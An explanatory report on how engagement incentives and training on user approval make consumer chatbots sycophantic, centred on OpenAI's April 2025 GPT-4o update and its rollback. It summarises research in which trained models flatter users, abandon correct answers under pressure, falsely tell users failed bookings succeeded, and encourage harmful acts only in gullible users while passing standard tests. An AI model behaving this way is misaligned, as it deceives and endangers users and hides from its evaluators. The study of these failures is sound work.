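# Engagement incentives and commercial motives for safety in consumer chatbots

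## What rewards a chatbot company for safety, and what rewards it for engagement?

Consumer chatbots are computer programs that converse with members of the public using large language models, systems that learn to produce fluent text from enormous quantities of existing text. More than a billion people a week use the best known, ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. They ask it about tax forms, chemistry homework and their marriages. A smaller group of products, companion apps such as Replika, offer a chatbot mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Companies have commercial reasons to make their chatbots safe, because a harmful one can drive away customers and lead to court damages and fines. The companies also earn money from people who come back often. These two motives usually favor the same choices, since people tend to stop using a chatbot once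 they notice that its advice is bad, but they conflict when people like something that harms them.

OpenAI faced that conflict in April 2025, while choosing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. It ran an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone tried the same version and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too free with praise. The decision-makers received the users' reaction as test data and the team's as an impression. OpenAI released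 the version on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

### Reasons to make a chatbot safe

Companies preparing to sell shares to the public have to tell investors what could go wrong, so their filings are a good place to find their safety motives in their own words. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed such a document in October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious safety incident could bring reputational damage, a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if another company's model caused it. If the whole industry shares the blame for one company's lapse, a careful company gets only part of the benefit of its care, which weakens the motive somewhat.

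A chatbot company's reputation with the public can affect its sales to businesses. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. A scandal among individual users could therefore lose Anthropic corporate contracts. But this route to corporate sales also depends on individuals enjoying the product, so Anthropic has an incentive to please them too.

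Courts and regulators can also give companies a reason to make chatbots safer. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI already faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. In June 2026, days after OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, the attorneys general (chief legal officers) of 42 US states were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). An investigation is especially unwelcome when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

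The filings are a poor guide to how much these fears influence decisions inside a company. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before going public. Anthropic's 93 pages are good evidence that it regards lawsuits and scandal as possible costs, but little evidence of how a product team chooses between two versions of a model.

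### Reasons to want more use

Subscriptions reward engagement most directly. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest use computing power without paying for it. The company earns money from them if they form a habit and subscribe, or if they see advertisements, which OpenAI introduced in 2026.

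Investors add to the pressure to grow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI has also committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It needs growth to pay for that, and it needs to show growth to the investors who fund it in the meantime.

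Usage also gives chatbot companies data. They can train on users' ratings of answers, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update. A larger user base allows larger A/B tests, which can detect smaller differences between versions.

Engagement is a means to revenue rather than the final goal. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a December 2026 memo in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". In an example quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, he said that if the same spending would win more users in one region and more expected revenue in another, OpenAI should favour the second. So a company may care less about a person who chats for hours but will never pay.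 It still cares a great deal about whether subscribers stay and renew each month.

### What the engagement metrics record

An engagement metric measures how much people use a product. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, colleagues wondered why it would matter whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure at the company.

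| Metric | What it counts | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users (also weekly, monthly) | Different people who use the product in the period | Someone who asked one question and someone who talked all night |
| Retention | The share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month | Coming back because it helped and coming back because it is hard to stop |
| Time spent, messages sent | How long or how heavily people use it | A long piece of useful work and a short task that the chatbot dragged out |
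| Thumbs up or down | A user's verdict on one answer, from those who bother to click | A correct answer and a welcome one |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two answers a user picks | The answer that pleases now and the answer that serves the user next month |

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track how regularly people come back, and it treats a return visit as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful. That inference is sound for a spreadsheet but not for cigarettes, whose customers also return daily. Retention is evidence of usefulness only if other evidence rules out compulsion.

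In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use need not be the cause, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company that judged satisfaction by daily use would count these people among its most satisfied customers.

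### Why a measured goal crowds out an unmeasured one

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer wants two things but can measure only one. Paying for the measured task affects how workers divide their attention between tasks, as well as how hard they work. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will teach the basic skills that the tests cover, and may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests miss.

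The same logic applies to a chatbot team. Suppose a team has ten weeks before a release to split between raising the return rate and checking how the model talks to people in distress. A dashboard shows the return rate every morning, but no dashboard shows how those conversations go. Suppose the release's value is the square root of the weeks spent on one task multiplied by the weeks spent on the other. Five weeks on each gives a value of 5, and nine weeks on the return rate with one on checking gives 3. Spending all ten weeks on the return rate gives 0, however many people return.

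Now the company offers a bonus for each point on the return rate. Every week that the team moves out of checking raises its pay, and it loses nothing by moving them, so it moves them all and the company ends up with the release worth 0. Even a small bonus has this effect, because the team has no incentive to keep checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in cases like this, where the task that nobody can measure is vital, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. On a fixed wage they have no reason to favour either task, so they will split their time as the employer asks.

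That result is extreme because the two tasks compete for exactly the same hours. In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task rises and falls with this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is what it gains from a little more of the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much harder work on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for the measured task should shrink, possibly below zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly.

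Much of the disagreement about chatbots is about that sign. In the same 2025 post, OpenAI says its goals are aligned with its users' goals, because people will keep using and paying for a chatbot that really helps them. This is probably right for accuracy on a tax question, because the user eventually finds out about the mistake. Undeserved praise is different, because the user may enjoy it and never find out that it was undeserved.

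Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence comes from sales forces and fast-food restaurants, and software engineers care about more than their bonuses. Still, the reward in the argument need not be money. A company-wide target can have the same effect, and in October 2025 Turley sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Brockman's memo of December 2026 is similarly lopsided. It made revenue, which comes with a figure, the most important business metric, while promising to "thread safety and security through everything we do".

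The theory also suggests solutions. One is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. OpenAI had more or less done this, with a product team that watched the metrics and a separate team that judged the model's behaviour, but someone above both teams still had to weigh the metrics against that judgment. Another is to replace the reward with a rule, which Holmstrom and Milgrom expect wherever performance is hard to assess. A launch-blocking test, one whose failure stops a release, is such a rule. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

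### Flattery, companion personas and emotional reliance

When people call chatbots "addictive" or "manipulative," they are often grouping together at least three problems, and a company can fix one without fixing the others.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, that models exist to help people and so should not flatter them or always agree with them. When a user mockingly asked the April 2025 version of GPT‑4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Encouragement is pleasant, and someone with a new idea often needs a little of it. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted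 that being useful or supportive can have unintended side effects. The line between support and flattery depends on facts that a chatbot may not have.

A companion persona is a product feature that presents the chatbot as a friend, partner or character, often with a name and a memory of past conversations. Replika let users create friends like this, and many users fell in love with them, according to the app's former head of AI. People want personas for company, for play, or because it is easier to confess things to a character than to someone they know. A persona doesn't have to flatter its user. A companion could be written to tell users they are wrong, and a plain office assistant with no persona can praise a terrible business plan.

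Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace a user's other relationships or harm their wellbeing. Few people seek this dependence, but it can grow out of wanting comfort at any hour without owing anyone a favour. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

OpenAI's later models give some evidence that these problems are separate. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less validating model. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study found that GPT-5 did much better in conversations that imitated mental health crises, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

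### Three ways engagement overrides a safeguard

A safeguard is any training choice, product limit or launch rule that a company adopts to reduce harm. Companies drop safeguards for both good and bad reasons. For example, a filter that blocks discussion of breast cancer should be removed. Engagement overrides a safeguard only when the prospect of more use, or the fear of less, is the deciding factor. This can happen at three points.

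A company may release a model over internal objections when its engagement metrics look good. The clearest example is OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI has admitted that it launched the update based on positive signals from users, after some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

A company may **weaken a safeguard after launch** because users dislike it or use drops. In October 2025, after complaints that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality and said it would allow erotic conversations for adults. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had first been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. If that was true, the change was closer to adjusting the safeguard than overriding it, so judging such cases depends on what the company knew when it loosened the rule.

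**A company may know of a risk but never build a test for it**, and put its effort elsewhere. This is the hardest of the three to prove, because an unwritten test leaves no record, and ignorance or a staff shortage could also explain its absence. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its own Model Spec told models to avoid it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Ignorance is not a good explanation here, because OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and work on a test was already under way when that month's GPT-4o update went out.

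## How does training on user approval produce flattery?

OpenAI had a published rule against flattery, but the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people anyway. Companies can't simply write such a rule into a chatbot, because they shape its behavior largely by scoring its answers and training it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. If people give agreeable answers high scores, the chatbot will tend to become more agreeable.

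### From example answers to scored answers

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next word in a text. It contains a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in text. Companies turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which OpenAI does in two stages.

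In supervised fine-tuning, the company trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the company scores them on several qualities, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. These scores are called reward signals, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well. The weight the company gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

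Human approval often enters through a preference model. The company shows paid raters pairs of answers and records which one they choose. It then trains a second model to predict those choices, and uses that model to score far more answers than people could read. A standard formula links the scores to the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

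The company fits scores to raters' choices between answers, so that the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. If raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, agreement earns extra points whether or not anyone intended it.

Users supply approval more directly when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, as they did for the April 2025 update. Approval can also come in after training, when a company A/B tests candidate models. Choosing the candidate that users like best is another round of optimisation for approval, even if the reward signals contained none. If each candidate has a one in five chance of being a flatterer, and users always like a flatterer best, a company that releases its only candidate has a 20% chance of releasing a flatterer. A company that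 builds four and releases the users' favourite has a 59% chance.

### When the flattering answer wins

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that has a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. The company gives approval a weight of w and quality the remaining 1 − w, so the totals are:

Candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

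Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two answers have equal totals when w, the weight on approval, is one third. At a weight of 0.3 the candid answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69, and at 0.4 the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. So a company can give quality more weight than approval and still reward flattery.

In real training, a model can write many different answers, and a candid but tactful one might score 0.8 on both counts. Flattery would then beat it only if approval had a weight above two thirds. But training can reward the tactful answer only if the model sometimes writes it.

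The example also assumes that the company can measure quality. If the raters miss the flaw in the plan, they might give the flattering answer 0.8 for quality too, and it would then score higher overall at any approval weight above zero.

Finally, the higher-scoring answer doesn't simply replace the other one. Training shifts the odds between them, and how far it shifts them depends on how hard the company optimises. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the size of the shift for an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

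new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β is the optimisation pressure. In the example with a weight of 0.4, flattery leads by 0.04. If the model flattered 20% of the time before this stage, it flatters 27% of the time afterwards with β at 10, and 65% with β at 50. If it had flattered only 1% of the time before, a β of 50 would raise that to about 7%. A small bias in the reward therefore matters most when the model already gives both answers fairly often.

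Shapira and colleagues also prove that, under gentle training pressure, agreement with false beliefs rises if answers that agree with the user's mistake earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Under strong pressure, the average no longer reliably predicts the result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

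### How strongly raters and preference models favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards agreement in human preference data that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. It correctly predicted 71% of the choices on pairs it hadn't seen, about as accurate as a large preference model trained on the same data.

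Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, so their lean towards agreement was not a general preference for false answers.

The same researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The preference model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

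The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy than the 45% figure. The researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was persuasive and polished, while the bare correction gave no reasons. A judge that likes detail would also have chosen the sycophantic answer. The 45% figure comes from a comparison in which both answers made an argument.

Crowd-workers who compared the same kinds of answers also tended to choose corrections that came with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Users may well be harder to please when a correction concerns their own beliefs.

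Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user said they liked. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were one cause among several, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The assistants they tested are long out of date, so rates such as Claude 1.3 wrongly admitting a mistake on 98% of questions are weak evidence about today's products.

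### When the user is also the judge

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but a user who clicks thumbs up has just described their worries and opinions in the conversation. The model can therefore tailor its answers to that user, which gives it more ways to earn approval during training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. The conversations covered therapy-style chats, booking travel, deciding whether to do something risky, and politics.

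Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy chats, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded support. In the booking task, the booking tool failed, and simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot told them so. They couldn't see the tool, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

All the users in those runs gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. So the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The background text implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give appropriate advice to the rest. The result held when the researchers removed the explicit hints about gullibility.

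This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set it off.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harm, so the results don't show how many such users exist or how strongly they would reward it. They do show that if such users exist, even a small share of them is enough for training to produce harmful behavior. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), also became harmful when all users were exploitable.

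### Flattery that nobody voted for

Since then, researchers have used open models whose developers publish intermediate versions to find out which training stage introduces sycophancy. Their findings complicate the claim that training on user approval causes it.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "That's wrong!" After supervised fine-tuning, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it switched 32% of the time.

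Only 11 of the pairs used to train OLMo, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded caving in. Human raters hadn't picked the better answers. For about half the pairs, OLMo's developers had labelled the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model happened to be 22.5 times more likely to cave in under pressure, so training OLMo to write more like it and less like the tiny model also made OLMo more likely to cave in.

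Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the labels. The model caved in 35% of the time when trained on the large-versus-tiny pairs with the original labels, and 0.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. Across 15 models that they trained with different pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Approval may still be an indirect cause, if the large model first learned sycophancy from people's ratings, but the experiment didn't test that.

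Preference training can make models either more or less likely to give in to users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 model versions from five families at different stages of training. Tülu 3 gave in most often after it was trained to imitate example answers, and less often after preference training. OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage.

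Yao and colleagues also argue that earlier studies disagreed because they were measuring two different behaviours. Base models already defer to a claim in the question, and give a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, but they mostly stick to an answer once they have given it. The researchers grouped questions by how firmly the model held its answer. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group. The released chat versions abandoned more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly.

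These were mainly small models answering multiple-choice questions in a two-turn conversation, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial chatbot. The timing is still informative, because the models learned to give in during post-training, and some did so before the preference stage began.

### Training a model to sound warm

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this changes more than their tone in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 29 April 2026). They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy and validating language, while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from Llama-8b, which has 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o. Neither the rewriting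 nor the training used an approval signal.

The warm models made more mistakes on factual questions, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by an estimated 7.43 percentage points across all models and tasks, which is a better summary than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. This is still a large increase, because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. On medical questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 points.

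The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew in situations where a friend might tell a white lie. When users included a false belief in the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model tells them they are right.

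As a control, the researchers trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. A company that relied on those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

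One objection is that the researchers asked for validating language, so the training may have taught the models to validate people. But the rewritten replies were supposed to keep their facts, and a check of 50 of them was meant to confirm that. The models went further than these examples and began to validate false claims. Commercial training is more elaborate, and a company that rewards accuracy as well as warmth might avoid some of the loss of accuracy.

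### What reduces sycophancy during training

The most direct way to reduce flattery is to use a better judge of the model's answers. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 preference model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it was scoring. In another test, they told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had a judge pick the best one. About 75% of the winning answers were sycophantic when the ordinary preference model was the judge, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Sycophantic answers won even with the ideal judge when the model hadn't written a truthful one.

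Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses the user's belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level before reinforcement learning. In the business plan example, with a weight of 0.4, that penalty would be 0.04, just enough to cancel the flattering answer's advantage in reward. The rest of the reward is unchanged, which should appeal to a company that wants to keep the benefits of user feedback. But the penalty depends on recognising when agreement is a mistake, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for a business plan or a quarrel with a spouse.

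Removing bad examples from the training data has worked less well. Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 examples that a detection method linked to sycophancy, but the rate barely changed because the sycophancy came from small effects spread across the whole dataset. Changing which models supplied the examples helped more. When they trained OLMo only on pairs drawn from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as it did with the full dataset. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated it, but that also trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers, so the method is useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy.

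Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total, but the therapy model stayed harmful even as its scores on standard tests improved. They also used GPT-4o-mini to discard conversations it classified as harmful. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

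Suppressing one type of sycophancy may also leave others in place. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier reading only the text of the answers identified the type just 57.8% of the time, yet the types were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy while training for warmth, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they did not test either idea. A comparison of models by Yao and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. When a user suggested a wrong answer after the model had given the right one, every OLMo 2 chat version switched even on the questions where it had been most certain. Qwen2.5 Instruct, a released model of about the same size, switched on only about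 a quarter of such questions.

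## Why did OpenAI launch, and then withdraw, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company training a chatbot on user approval and releasing a version that flattered users. OpenAI published two explanations within about a week, and seven months later Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported employees' recollections. The accounts agree about most of what happened but differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff had identified the flattery before the launch, which bears on whether the company missed the problem or overrode a warning about it.

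### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* described subtle changes that made GPT-4o "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. OpenAI published no new benchmark scores because it considered the improvements hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. But he conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for flattering people, and promised a fix, The Decoder reported.

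Complaints spread over the weekend. The critics included Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, and Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy*. Other users tried to elicit flattery. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and GPT-4o replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Another said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats, and the chatbot appeared to reassure them, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

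On Sunday 27 April, Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. This is quick because it requires no retraining. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that prompting could not easily remove flattery learned in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

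On Monday 28 April, the ChatGPT teams met at short notice, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The switch took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version first, and paying users got it on Tuesday, the day OpenAI published its first explanation. A longer explanation followed on 2 May.

### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For an update, its engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April adjustments included better use of user feedback, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have tipped the model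 into sycophancy.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not describe the primary signal or publish the weight given to each signal.

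The earlier business plan example shows how separate tests can miss this kind of problem. The flattering answer scores higher once approval carries more than a third of the weight. Suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.25, and three adjustments each raise it by 0.04. Any one of them brings it to 0.29, and the candid answer still wins by 0.713 to 0.687. All three together bring it to 0.37, and the flattering answer wins by 0.711 to 0.689. An engineer who tested the adjustments one at a time would have approved all three. The numbers are invented, and memory or fresher data might encourage flattery in some other way. In this example, only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem, and OpenAI's tests of the combined model did not measure sycophancy.

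OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that the teams examined what went into the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The cleanest check would be to train the model again without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reported no such comparison in either post.

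The thumbs signal is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was already flattering people before April. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs data, and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. But OpenAI had already trained the model on users' preferences in another way. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, cites people involved in the training who said OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI's first post also described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, so it may have used the clicks in some other way before making them a separate reward signal.

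### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They tried the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety on some users. The version that did best, which staff called HH, brought people back more often.

OpenAI checked a model in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations tested its maths, coding, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts. Safety evaluations covered misuse and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also did "vibe checks", which were long conversations with the model. Finally, an A/B test measured how a small number of users reacted, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and their usage patterns.

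Only the vibe check gave cause for concern. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and then counted clicks of the same kind in the test. A model that has learned to earn approval through flattery should do well on such a test, whether or not approval was the right training goal.

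OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results solely because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone and had doubts about HH, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. Altman's remark about glazing suggests that the company's leaders knew about the problem around the time of the launch, although he may have been responding to early complaints.

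Some of the most damaging details come from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not name. Four employees told them that HH's users were more likely to return daily, three described the Slack channel, and one member of Model Behavior said the team thought HH felt off. OpenAI's post independently confirms that some testers felt this way but doesn't mention return rates or the channel. Many of the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, while others spoke with the company's approval.

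Turley spoke on the record about the audience-measurement firm that OpenAI hired in 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Before hiring the firm, which it later bought, OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive its research demonstrations were. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that return rates had become an important measure by April 2025, but they do not attribute this to Turley or anyone else.

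### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with an earlier version, released on 27 March, that staff called GG. The company had announced GG in a single post on Twitter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, found a frustrating way to introduce a new model. GG quickly took second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. OpenAI called it more intuitive, creative and collaborative in its release notes.

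When OpenAI restored GG, it told users they were getting a model with more balanced responses. GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates had covered GG too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. They give no source for this, though it fits the improvements OpenAI had advertised in March. To Vima reports that the restored model remained sycophantic.

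OpenAI said on 29 April that it was working on further fixes. Its release notes list one later change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August, which was meant to make GPT-4o call the image generator when a user asked for a picture. OpenAI may have made other changes without listing them, but according to the public record, it removed the extra flattery that people had noticed within days and left the flattery they had put up with since March in the default model for about three more months.

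### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

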